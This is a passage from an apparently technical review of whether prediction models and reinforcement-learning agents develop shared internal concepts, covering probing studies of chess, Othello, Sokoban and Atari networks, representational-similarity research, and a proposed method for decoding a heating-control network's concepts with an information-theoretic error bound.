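| Starting position | Skill subtracted | No change | Skill added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal board | 11.9% | 69.6% | 72.3% |
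| After 20 random moves | 5.9% | 16.7% | 43.2% |

The table gives the larger network's win rate against Stockfish. Adding the skill vector helped most in games that began with random moves. Karvonen attributes this to the network otherwise continuing the game as a weak player would. Player skill is thus a real example of the player-type latent from the game of diamonds and hearts.

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) give reasons to be more cautious about chess predictors. They trained 24 transformers with 86 million parameters each, using human, computer and random games and several training methods. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the most data predicted legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. The researchers then had each network play against a program that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an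 illegal reply.

Every network made illegal moves against this opponent. One trained on 10 million random games did so in 97% of games. Another, trained on 16 million human games, did so in about 39% of games, but in 86% when the game began with 60 random moves. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game went on longer than any in their training data, although a representation of the board alone shouldn't depend on how many moves came before.

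Balogh and Jelasity also argue that most of the networks don't use the board that a probe can decode. The change in the activations that would most affect the decoded board was almost perpendicular to the change that would most affect the next move. In another test, the opponent tried to make the decoded board as inaccurate as possible. When this led the network trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the decoded board 86% of the time, so the activations usually contained enough information to reject it.

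This result may not contradict Karvonen's, because Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Karvonen's probes for the board were most accurate at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network and layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. They also classified pieces as "mine" and "yours", while Balogh and Jelasity's classified them as white and black. A network could use the board in its middle layers and have little use for it in the last. But the illegal moves show that a concept can be present and easy to decode without controlling what the network does.

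### Chess concepts in agents

AlphaZero is a chess agent that learned by playing against itself. Its network takes in the board, suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a search program uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for human concepts that take some work to calculate, such as king safety and mobility, because the board itself is part of the input and finding it in the activations wouldn't be interesting. They measured these concepts with formulas from ordinary chess programs, and fitted linear probes for them at every stage of the network and at many points in its training.

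Many of the concepts could be predicted more accurately from AlphaZero's activations than from its input, so by this test AlphaZero had learned them. Concepts developed in a very similar way in a second training run. The value of the pieces mattered early in training to the network's estimates of who was winning, while king safety and mobility became important later.

AlphaZero was not trained on human games, so finding human chess concepts in it is better evidence for convergence than finding human-like concepts in a language model. The rules of chess and the goal of winning were apparently enough to produce them. However, AlphaZero's concepts only partly matched human ones, and McGrath and colleagues point out that their probes measure only correlation. The probes don't show that AlphaZero uses the concept of king safety to choose its moves.

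Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the same agent for concepts that people *don't* have. They represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, and used the search program to find directions that distinguish the plans it chose. They then kept only the directions that passed two further tests:

- **Novelty:** the direction contains information that appears when AlphaZero processes positions from its own games but not when it processes positions from human games.
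- **Teachability:** another AI system that lacks the concept can learn it from examples and perform better on a related task.

Four chess grandmasters studied positions that illustrated these concepts and then chose AlphaZero's moves more often in similar positions. In one example, most players would capture a piece near the enemy king, while AlphaZero retreats its queen to prepare an attack on the other side of the board. According to Schut and colleagues, many of the new concepts combine familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of good play.

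Four people are a very small sample, and the novelty test compares two sets of positions in one network rather than comparing AlphaZero with a network that learned from human games. The study still points to a problem for reference models. Human games contain few of the situations where these concepts matter, so learning the concepts would do little to improve a model's predictions of those games. A model that predicts AlphaZero's games might learn them.

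In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, without its search program. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could decode a later move in that line from the network's activations. Disturbing the activations for the later move's square also made the network worse at choosing its current move. So the network seems to take future moves into account even without the search program.

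### Plans and maps

Agents in simpler environments also represent their future actions. In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze to marked squares but can't pull them, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) studies an agent that learned Sokoban from rewards, without an explicit model of the game. The researchers probed its activations for two concepts on every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Together, these concepts form a plan, and the researchers could change what the agent did by editing the plan in its activations.

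Both concepts appeared early in training. The agent trained for 250 million steps, and the probes improved most within the first 50 million. Bush and colleagues had to train new probes at each stage because the right answers depend on what the agent will do, and that changed as it learned.

This dependence matters when comparing the agent with a predictor. A predictor that learns what happens after any sequence of moves doesn't need the concept "the agent will push this box left", because it receives the moves as input, but a predictor trained on records of this agent would benefit from it. Baltieri and colleagues suggest that researchers who look for a network's beliefs about its environment could use similar methods to look for its beliefs about itself. The Sokoban plans are an example of what such a search could find.

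Navigation requires different concepts. Li and colleagues note that agents sometimes develop what look like internal representations of the world without being given an explicit model. They cite Wijmans and colleagues (2023), who studied agents that navigate simulated buildings without vision. These agents sense only their own movement and have to remember where they have been. Wijmans and colleagues could decode a rough map of the surroundings from the agents' memory, although training never rewarded them for making maps.

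The map was also selective, as the agents tended to forget detours that turned out not to matter for reaching the goal. A predictor that had to forecast what would happen if the agent went back that way would need to remember them. This fits the theory well, because the agents kept a concept they couldn't recover from their current input and dropped details their goal didn't require.

### Predictors built into agents

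A predictor is easier to find in agents that contain it as a separate part. In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) examined two such systems, IRIS and DIAMOND, which learned the video games Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each screen into 16 symbols and uses a transformer to predict the next symbols. DIAMOND generates the next screen by gradually removing noise from an image. With both systems, an agent can practise inside the simulated game.

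Zhang fitted linear probes to 10,000 screens from each game. The table gives the results for Breakout as R², the share of the variation in a feature that the probe explains. A negative value means the probe predicts the feature less accurately than always guessing its average.

| Feature | Raw pixels | IRIS | DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position of the ball | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Vertical position of the ball | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
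| Position of the paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A linear probe can read the paddle and the score from the pixels, so they don't count as learned. The ball's position does count as learned, although neither system represents its height very well. More complex probes were only slightly better in most cases, so the representations are close to linear. In Pong, which has fewer objects on the screen, the probes explained at least 95% of the variation in the ball's position.

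In IRIS, most of this comes from the part that compresses the screen. Probes of that part predict the ball's horizontal position in Breakout with an R² of 0.83, and the transformer that does the forecasting raises this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests the transformer specialises in how things change over time, which probes of a single screen can't measure.

Zhang also intervened on IRIS in Breakout by pushing the activations along the probes' directions. The size of the push correlated with the size of the change in the forecasts at about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. But this correlation is weak evidence. Zhang measured the change as a KL divergence, which is zero without a push and can't be negative, so for small pushes in any direction it grows roughly with the square of the push. Evenly spread numbers from 0 to 1 also have a correlation of 0.97 with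 their squares. To show that the probe's direction for the ball is special, Zhang would have to compare it with random directions or check that the predicted ball moves to the right place.

The differences between the directions are a little more informative. A push of the same size changed the forecasts 16 times as much along the paddle's direction as along the ball's. The forecasts may depend more on the paddle, or the network may just be more sensitive in general to changes along that direction.

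Zhang probed only the predictors, not the policies trained inside them. A policy might represent less than its predictor does. For example, the best paddle move doesn't depend on the score, so the policy could discard the score without losing any points.

MuZero's model fits its environment less well. Its training only requires it to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices, which is close to value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He et al., 2023) tested whether the model could also evaluate other policies. Its evaluations became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one MuZero had been following. MuZero can still plan well because its search concentrates on moves its own policy favours, where the model is most reliable.

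IRIS and DIAMOND have to predict what appears on the screen, so they have to represent the ball, while MuZero only has to represent whatever helps it choose among moves it is already likely to make. An engineer who wants to use part of an agent as a reference model should therefore find out how the agent was trained before relying on its concepts.

### Predictors and agents in the same environment

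All of this evidence comes from separate experiments, so it is hard to compare predictors with agents. Karvonen's network and AlphaZero both play chess, but they differ in their training data, their inputs and the concepts that researchers looked for. If one has a concept and the other seems to lack it, any of these differences could be responsible.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues made a slightly better controlled comparison in Othello. They trained two networks with the same design, one on random games and the other on games by expert players. They changed each square in each network's internal board and measured how much the network's top prediction changed. In the random-game network, the squares that affected the prediction were almost exactly those that made the predicted move legal. Many other squares also affected the expert-game network's prediction, presumably because good players consider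 the whole board.

This suggests that players' purposes affect how a network uses a concept, even when the network only predicts their moves. But the expert-game network learned from only about 112,000 games, while the other learned from 20 million random ones. The expert-game network also represented the board less accurately, with errors on 9.4% of squares at best. Karvonen's results with far more human games suggest that the shortage of data was probably the cause. Also, neither Othello network is an agent that learned by trying to win.

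The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Go. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) applies linear probes to two networks, one trained to imitate human moves and the other trained by reinforcement learning. The probes predict which Go terms a human commentator will use about a position. Both networks contain information about these terms, so a predictor of human moves and an agent that plays to win share some human concepts.

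The paper acknowledges that linear probing is correlational, so the results don't show that either network uses the concepts. The imitator is also an unusual predictor, because it predicts the choices of skilled players, which makes it close to an agent. A network that only predicted which moves are legal might share much less with the agent.

The table shows which concepts these experiments found. "Not tested" means that none of the studies described here looked for the concept in that kind of system, so it is not evidence that the concept is absent.

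| Concept | In predictors | In agents | Direct comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello board | Found, and changing it changes the predicted moves | Not tested | None |
| Chess board | Found, but its use in the last layer is doubtful | Part of AlphaZero's input | None |
| Skill of chess players | Found, and changing it changes the quality of play | Not tested | None |
| King safety, mobility and similar chess concepts | Not tested | Found in AlphaZero, by probes only | None |
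| Chess concepts absent from human games | Not tested | Found in AlphaZero | None |
| Future moves or plans | Not tested | Found in Leela Chess Zero and a Sokoban agent, with effects on behaviour | None |
| Map of the surroundings | Not tested | Found in blind navigation agents, with irrelevant detours missing | None |
| Position of the ball in Breakout and Pong | Found in IRIS and DIAMOND | Not tested in the policies | None |
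| Go terms used by human commentators | Found in a network that imitates human moves | Found in a network trained by reinforcement learning | Yes, by probes only |

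## Evidence from comparing and transferring representations

A probe can find only the concepts researchers think to look for. Some avoid this limit by comparing two networks' whole internal states. They calculate how similar the states are, join part of one network to part of another, or reuse one network's features for a new task. An engineer could do all of this with the forecasting and heating networks without first guessing what either represents. But the results are harder to interpret. None of these methods directly measures H(Λ | M), the uncertainty about a latent given a system's state, which is the quantity the translation theorem bounds.

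### What the methods measure

A **similarity index** is a number calculated from the activations of two networks on matching inputs. Two indices matter most here:

- **Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap.** For each input, list the k other inputs whose activations are closest to its own in the first network, and do the same in the second. The score is the average share of the lists that the networks have in common.
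- **Centred kernel alignment (CKA).** Let X and Y be tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per input and an average of zero in each column. Then CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two sets of activations are the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale.

Suppose network A stores the weather as +10 or −10 and the state of a window as +1 or −1. The two variables are independent, and each is equally likely to take either value. The table compares network A with two possible versions of network B.

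| What network B stores | CKA with network A | Uncertainty about the window given B's state (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The weather as ±10 and nothing about the window | 0.99995 | 1 |
| The weather as ±1 and the window as ±10 | 0.02 | 0 |

The first version of B contains no information about the window but gets an almost perfect score, because CKA depends mostly on whatever varies most. The second version gets a very low score, although multiplying one of its numbers by ten and dividing the other by ten turns its state into A's. So neither a high nor a low CKA score shows whether one network's latent is a function of the other's state.

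Comparing two networks' similarity scores is conclusive only if they match perfectly. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, prove that if two networks give every pair of concepts exactly the same similarity, a linear map that preserves distances translates one network's representations into the other's. Real matches are far from perfect, so the concept an engineer cares about may be in the part that doesn't match.

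**Stitching** joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small adapter. Researchers train only the adapter. If the combined network works, the adapter must have computed whatever the later layers needed from the first network's state. The adapter is then a translation in the theorem's sense, but only of the information the task requires. For example, a stitched heating network could run the building perfectly even if the adapter translated only "this room needs more heat".

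**Transfer** means training a new output on top of a network's existing features. Success shows that the features contain, in a usable form, the information the new task needs. If transfer fails, the features may lack that information or may hold it in a form the new output can't easily use.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim based on these methods comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which proposes that networks trained on different data and with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

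Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that models that could solve more tasks were more similar to one another. They then gave language models the captions of Wikipedia images, gave vision models the images themselves, and compared each input's ten nearest neighbours in the two kinds of model. Better language models agreed more closely with vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, so even the best pair shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. With the 1,024 images in the test, unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

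They also gave a theoretical reason to expect convergence. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under ideal conditions, such a network gives observations a and b vectors that satisfy

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. Suppose that each event in the world produces exactly one picture and one caption, and that either is enough to identify the event. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for captions, so a vision network and a language network learn the same similarities, apart from the constant. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the event is an exact natural latent between the picture and the caption.

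Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. A photograph and its caption might both show that a bird is on a branch, while only the photograph shows the bird's pose. The two networks should then represent the bird and the branch similarly, but not necessarily the pose. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and found that more detailed captions made the two networks' representations more similar.

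They also argue that networks should converge because each additional task rules out some of the representations that would otherwise work. This argument applies only to systems that do well at many tasks, and they say that special-purpose systems might rely on shortcuts instead. Consistent with this, they found that the representations of CLIP, a vision model trained to match images with text, became less similar to those of language models after further training on a single classification task. A heating network is highly specialized, so the hypothesis gives little reason to expect it to share a predictor's concepts.

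### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger. When activations have many more dimensions than there are inputs, chance correlations add up. For example, two networks whose activations were random noise in 4,096 dimensions would have a CKA of about 0.8 on 1,024 inputs. Deeper networks also tend to score higher, because researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score, and deeper networks have more pairs.

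Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling the captions among the images, recalculating the score many times, and finding the level τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. The corrected score is

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

where s is the original score and 1 is the maximum. Before the correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with size. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which inputs are close to which others, but not on the distances between them.

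Even the neighbours may agree only at a coarse level. Suppose two networks sort 1,000 images into the same 100 categories of ten, but arrange the images within each category at random. If k is 9, each image's nearest neighbours are the rest of its category in both networks, so the score is 1. With a million images in the same 100 categories, each category contains 10,000 images and the expected score falls to about 0.001, although the networks still sort the images into the same categories.

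*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found much the same thing in real networks. With k fixed at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 images to 0.008 with 15 million. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same test. When k grew in proportion to the number of images, the overlap between vision and language models was stable too.

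Missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for a set of labelled photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. They then compared this agreement with the agreement between two vision models. Vision and language reached 83–92% of that level when measured by CKA, but only 51–58% when measured by an index that compares the ranking of all the distances between images. They also found that agreement was concentrated in the few directions along which activations vary most, which are the directions CKA weights most heavily.

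Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues in newer language models. Koepke and colleagues found that it levels off on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) suggests that poor captions obscure the trend. Among 21 language models, the correlation between similarity to a vision model and performance on a general knowledge test was 0.26 with short synthetic captions and 0.66 with careful human descriptions. Shortening those descriptions to a tenth of their length reduced the correlation only to 0.59, so quality seems to matter more than length. Similarity did not correlate significantly with performance in mathematics.

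These results are compatible, because Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 images and ten neighbours, which measures coarse agreement. They also found that vision and language models scored just above 0.3 on good captions, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) is more favourable to the hypothesis. It allows several captions per image and several images per caption, and reports that the models share subtle distinctions that match human judgments.

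Gideoni and colleagues make the strongest case against convergence. They collected pictures for 746 concepts and tested analogies, such as Paris is to France as London is to the UK, by adding and subtracting the networks' vectors. The right answer was among the top ten results more than 75% of the time for every text model, but less than 45% of the time for every vision model. A linear map that translates every concept exactly must preserve such relationships, so they conclude that no linear map can translate between vision and language, and that larger models won't change this.

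That conclusion is a little too strong for the evidence, because the analogies hold only approximately even in text. The results show that a linear translation is unlikely to work well on new concepts, but a nonlinear one might. A handful of photographs of France also contain little of what the word "France" conveys, and no network could recover the rest from them alone.

Both networks in the building read the same thermometers, so comparisons within one kind of data are more relevant to them than comparisons between pictures and text. Scores within one kind of data are much higher, but nearly all the models in these studies are general-purpose, so the scores don't show what happens when one of two networks has a narrow goal.

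### Translating embeddings without matched examples

If two networks represent the same things in the same arrangement, it should be possible to translate between their representations without knowing which ones come from the same input. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with text encoders, which turn passages into vectors so that passages with similar meanings are close together. Their system, vec2vec, learns to convert the vectors of two encoders into a shared space without training on any passage encoded by both.

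For one pair of encoders, 99% of translated vectors were closer to the correct vector than to any other in a batch of 8,192 passages. The correct vector's average rank was 1.19, compared with about 4,169 without translation, which is roughly what guessing would give.

This is better evidence of translation than a similarity score, because vec2vec produces a function from one network's state to the other's and the researchers tested it on individual passages. However, a translation can identify the right passage among thousands without preserving every concept. For example, it could lose whether the writer was being sarcastic and still match the passage by topic.

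The method also needs the points to be arranged irregularly enough to show which ones match. If they formed a perfect square, a quarter turn or a reflection across a diagonal would fit equally well. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) makes the general point that success without matched pairs depends on whether each space alone identifies the correspondence. The engineer in the office building has an easier problem, because both networks can be given the same sensor readings to produce matched examples. But nobody knows whether the heating network's state contains enough to translate.

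### Good forecasts and missing concepts

Transfer can fail badly even when a model is an excellent predictor. Vafa and colleagues trained a model that forecast planetary orbits almost perfectly, but it failed badly when they retrained it to output the force of gravity.

The law of gravity was the same in every simulated solar system, so this result is not a counterexample to the idea that predictors converge on natural concepts. A quantity that never varies has zero entropy, so every possible internal state trivially determines it, and the translation theorem places no constraint on how a network represents it. The theorem applies to things that differ from one system to another, such as the mass of the star or the size of an orbit.

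Even these need not take the form a physicist would choose. For planets much lighter than their star, the star's mass is proportional to the cube of an orbit's size divided by the square of its period. A network that stores the size and period of each orbit therefore has enough information to determine the star's mass, and it can forecast the planets' positions without calculating a force. Its description of the planets would be closer to Kepler's than to Newton's.

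So the need to predict well on the training task limits what information a network can discard, but leaves a lot of freedom in how it organises the information it keeps. Vafa and colleagues tested whether one orbit predictor had learned Newton's concepts, so their results don't show that two orbit predictors would fail to learn the same concepts as each other.

### Features from pretraining in control tasks

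Agents can use features that other networks learned for other purposes. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, took several vision networks already trained on ordinary images and froze them. For each network, they trained a predictor to forecast how its features would change after an action. A planner then searched for actions whose forecast outcome was close to a goal. The table gives the share of tasks the planner completed in three simulated environments: steering through a maze, pushing a block into position, and getting past a wall.

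| Vision network | How it learned | Maze | Block | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | An older convolutional design, used as a baseline | 76% | 26% | 30% |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 88% | 72% | 56% |
| SigLIP | Matching images with captions | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| DINOv2, small | Images without labels | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| DINOv2, large | Images without labels | 74% | 90% | 78% |

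The choice of features made a big difference, and the features came from networks that had never seen these tasks. MAE, whose training is the closest to prediction, beat ResNet everywhere but did worse than the small DINOv2. So prediction isn't obviously the best way to learn features for control, although the networks also differ in other ways.

As the predictors trained, those built on SigLIP and MAE generally came to resemble the one built on the small DINOv2, but the one built on ResNet did not. Predictors more similar to the small DINOv2 one didn't reliably complete more mazes. Those built on larger versions of DINOv2 resembled it most closely, yet they completed only 72–74% of the mazes, compared with 88% for the one built on MAE.

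The researchers also stitched these predictors together after their third layer, using small nonlinear adapters. In the maze, the combinations succeeded between 72% and 90% of the time. The wall was harder:

| First three layers | Last three layers | Success with the wall |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 62% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 64% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 42% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 50% |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 2% |
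| MAE | SigLIP | 0% |

Li, Ma and colleagues attribute the last two results mainly to MAE's weaker planning, because an adapter can't supply missing information. But that can't be the whole explanation, because MAE's own later layers succeed 56% of the time with the same input from its early layers. The early layers must therefore contain enough information for that success rate, and the adapter failed to put it into a form the other network could use. So stitching can miss a translation that exists, just as a linear probe can miss a concept.

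The scoring is also generous. The researchers divide a stitched network's success rate by the product of its parents' rates and count a score of 0.7 or more as substantial reuse. SigLIP joined to MAE scores about 1.04, which seems perfect, but it does worse than either parent.

More importantly, every system in this study pairs a predictor with a planner that chooses actions using the predictor's forecasts. The planner therefore relies on the predictor's concepts by design. The results show that those concepts are good enough for control, but not that a network trained directly on rewards would learn them.

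### When agents improve without learning to predict

Engineers increasingly train language models to predict what will happen after an action, hoping to make them better agents. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested whether better performance after this training shows that the agents have learned how their environment works.

They started with a language model of 7 billion parameters and two simulated environments that describe everything in text: ALFWorld, which sets household chores, and ScienceWorld, which sets science tasks. During training, the model received a situation and an action and had to predict the next observation. Its reward depended on how similar the prediction was to a target. Che and colleagues compared three versions of this training:

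- **Correct targets:** the observation that really followed the action.
- **Mismatched targets:** a real observation from some other moment.
- **Random rewards:** a coin flip that ignored the prediction.

None of the versions rewarded the model for completing tasks. The table shows the results in ALFWorld when the model could choose from a list of possible actions.

| Training | Correct predictions | Success per attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
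|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Correct targets | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The model trained on mismatched targets predicted much worse than the untrained model but succeeded three times as often. Its gain in success per attempt was about 89% of the gain from correct targets. Across both environments and a second training method, mismatched targets lowered prediction accuracy by 15.3 to 61.6 percentage points compared with correct ones, but lowered success per attempt by less than three points. In ScienceWorld, all the success rates were below 2%, so the comparison there is weak evidence.

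Training mostly improved how the models chose actions. In ALFWorld, 63% of the untrained model's steps were actions the environment couldn't carry out, compared with 14–20% after these three kinds of training. Trained models also compared more options and repeated themselves less. When Che and colleagues removed the list of possible actions, the model trained on correct targets solved 53% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for mismatched targets and 74% for random rewards.

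Correct targets did help somewhat when the list was available, giving the highest success rate per attempt. But most of the gain didn't depend on learning anything true about the environment. If the engineer adds a forecasting task to the heating network's training and the rooms become more comfortable, only a control like Che and colleagues' can show whether the network has learned the predictor's concept of an open window or has merely stopped opening and shutting the same valve over and over.

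False predictions also don't show that a model lacks an accurate representation of its environment. In one household task, the model trained on mismatched targets wrote that heating an apple in the microwave wouldn't work, then heated it that way and completed the task. Training had taught it to state false predictions, but it may still have had an accurate representation of the kitchen. Che and colleagues also compared models at 710 decision points. On average, the model trained on correct targets favoured the true next observation roughly 10,000 times more strongly than the model trained on mismatched targets did, but the two still chose similar actions after reasoning.

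Other evidence suggests that true predictions can help. Che and colleagues cite experiments in which Gupta and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of a Rubik's cube. This training made the state easier to decode with a probe, and networks with more accurate probes gained more from later training on rewards. Unlike Che and colleagues' measure of prediction accuracy, a probe measures what can be decoded from the network's internal state, where a shared concept would have to be.

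### A direct test

None of these experiments trains a predictor and an agent separately in the same environment and then measures what information each retains. Such an experiment could be quite small.

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) trained 45 transformers, each with about 4,000 parameters, to predict sequences in which a common cause influences two other symbols. Each symbol matches the cause with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the context, and the cause is sometimes hidden. The networks developed an internal variable that tracked the evidence about the cause, and changing this variable altered their predictions roughly as Bayes' rule requires. At 90%, the two symbols are equivalent to two flips of the bent coin, so the cause mediates between them but isn't redundant. Repeating each symbol several times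 would make the cause an approximate natural latent.

In a version for the office building, each episode would begin with two independent fair bits, W for whether it is freezing and V for whether a window is open. The first batch of observations, X₁, would contain ten readings of each bit, with each reading correct 90% of the time, and a bit N₁ that records whether a radiator is broken. The second batch, X₂, would contain new readings of W and V and an unrelated radiator bit, N₂. The pair (W, V) is then a natural latent to within a few thousandths of a bit, and N₁ affects only the first batch.

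Every network would read X₁, store one of 16 possible values, and lose access to X₁. This prevents it from looking everything up again, as a transformer can. A predictor would then forecast X₂, while separately trained agents would each work for a different reward. The theory says how much uncertainty would remain if each system stored only what it needed:

| Training | Uncertainty about W (bits) | Uncertainty about V (bits) |
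|---|---|---|
| Forecast X₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on X₂, with the bet revealed after the network stores its value | 0 | 0 |
| Open the valve for cold weather, and send somebody to shut an open window | 0 | 0 |
| Match the valve to the number of causes of heat loss (0, 1 or 2) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Say whether the radiator in the first batch is broken | 1 | 1 |

The table leaves out the few thousandths of a bit that come from noisy readings. In the fourth row, the agent needs only W + V. A total of 0 or 2 reveals both bits, but half the time the total is 1, which doesn't distinguish an open window from a cold day.

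Because the stored value M can take only 16 values, researchers could estimate H(W | M) and H(V | M) by counting how often each value occurs with each state of the weather and the window. Unlike a probe, this method can't miss information that M contains. Researchers should test all the networks on the same recorded episodes, which guarantees that the networks agree on the observables. They should also include untrained networks and networks trained on random rewards, to separate the effect of the goal from the effects of the design and of training in general. They could also use these networks to check the similarity indices and stitching, since they would know the true uncertainties.

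The agent in the fourth row is the most informative. If it can store only three values, it must merge the window with the cold day to do its job perfectly. With 16 values, it can keep them apart but gets no reward for doing so, and the theory doesn't determine which it will do. If such agents usually kept W and V separate, that would be direct evidence that training leads agents to a predictor's concepts even when their goals don't require them. If they merged the two, researchers could add a small reward for sending someone to the window and gradually increase it to find out how large it must be before an agent learns the distinction.

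## Building a reference model that shares an agent's concepts

Even if small experiments showed that agents tend to represent an open window and a cold day separately, engineers would still have to find those variables inside a working heating network. A reference model, which is a separate predictive model whose latents the engineers understand, could help them read the agent's concepts. None of the experiments described so far included one, but the theory suggests how to build it and how far to trust the result.

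### The construction

Suppose engineers want to know whether the heating network's internal state M at ten o'clock records that a window is open. They could proceed in six steps:

1. **Choose observables that both systems receive.** X₁ is every thermometer reading between nine and ten, and X₂ is every reading between eleven and noon. The hour's gap lets brief disturbances die away, such as somebody holding a door open.
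2. **Train a predictor on data that includes interventions.** The heating network runs the building until ten, and a random schedule then sets the valves until noon. The predictor therefore learns what each valve setting does, and not just what tends to follow the network's own choices.
3. **Search the predictor for natural latents.** Engineers train two small encoders on the predictor's internal states, one using only X₁ and the other only X₂. Training rewards the pair for producing the same label, and for producing a label that explains as much as possible of what X₁ and X₂ share.
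4. **Find out what the latents mean.** Somebody opens windows on randomly chosen days and turns off radiators on others, and the engineers check which labels change.
5. **Fit a decoder.** A small model learns to predict the label from the heating network's state M.
6. **Test the decoder.** Engineers try it in rooms and seasons that played no part in the fitting. They also change M until the decoder's answer flips, and check whether the network acts as if somebody had opened the window.

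The third step needs both rewards, because two encoders that always output the same constant would agree perfectly without explaining anything. The search could also fail, since Lorell's theorem guarantees that the latent exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

Both networks already have some of the information that connects the two hours, such as the outdoor temperature and the valve settings. The translation theorem's inequality still holds when every term is conditioned on this shared information, so engineers can exclude the weather and look for other conditions that last from nine until noon. They would probably find several at once, because a natural latent between the two hours would include broken radiators as well as open windows.

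They can still study the window separately, because the inequality only requires the predictor's latent to be redundant. If an hour of readings is enough to tell whether a window is open, the window label is redundant and has its own bound.

In the fourth step, if the label changes both when somebody opens a window and when they turn off a radiator, it means something closer to "too little heat". Once engineers are sure what the label means, they can compute it from X₁ for thousands of past days without sending anyone to look at the windows. The decoder can then learn from all those days.

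### An error budget

Suppose the heating network's state has a mediation error of 0.05 bits and the window label has a redundancy error of 0.02 bits. The theorem then gives

H(Λ | M) ≤ 0.05 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.09 bits

H(Λ | M) limits how often the best decoder can be wrong. If the less likely answer has probability p given M, the best decoder is wrong with probability p, and the remaining entropy is at least 2p bits. Averaged over all days, its error rate is at most half of H(Λ | M), or 4.5%. The error rate reaches 4.5% if M gives no information about the window on 9% of days and determines the answer on the rest. If the same uncertainty were spread evenly over all days, the error rate would be about 1.1%.

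The usefulness of this guarantee depends on how common the concept is. The table compares the guarantee with the performance of a decoder that ignores the agent and always gives the more common answer.

| How often the concept is true | Total entropy (bits) | Errors if the answer is always the common one | Errors guaranteed by the 0.09-bit bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 1 | 50% | At most 4.5% |
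| 1 case in 10 | 0.469 | 10% | At most 4.5% |
| 1 case in 100 | 0.081 | 1% | No guarantee beyond 1% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.1% | No guarantee beyond 0.1% |

If a pipe bursts on one day in 1,000, whether it bursts on a given day has an entropy of about 0.011 bits. The bound allows 0.09 bits of uncertainty, so M could satisfy it while containing no information about burst pipes. The errors would have to add up to less than 0.002 bits to guarantee any improvement over always answering "no".

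Engineers could avoid this by simulating a building where pipes burst on half of all days and measuring all the errors again. If the total were still 0.09 bits, the best decoder would be wrong at most 4.5% of the time in the simulation. But all of its mistakes could be false alarms, which would then occur on up to 9% of days without a burst. At that rate, the real building would have about 90 false alarms for every burst pipe.

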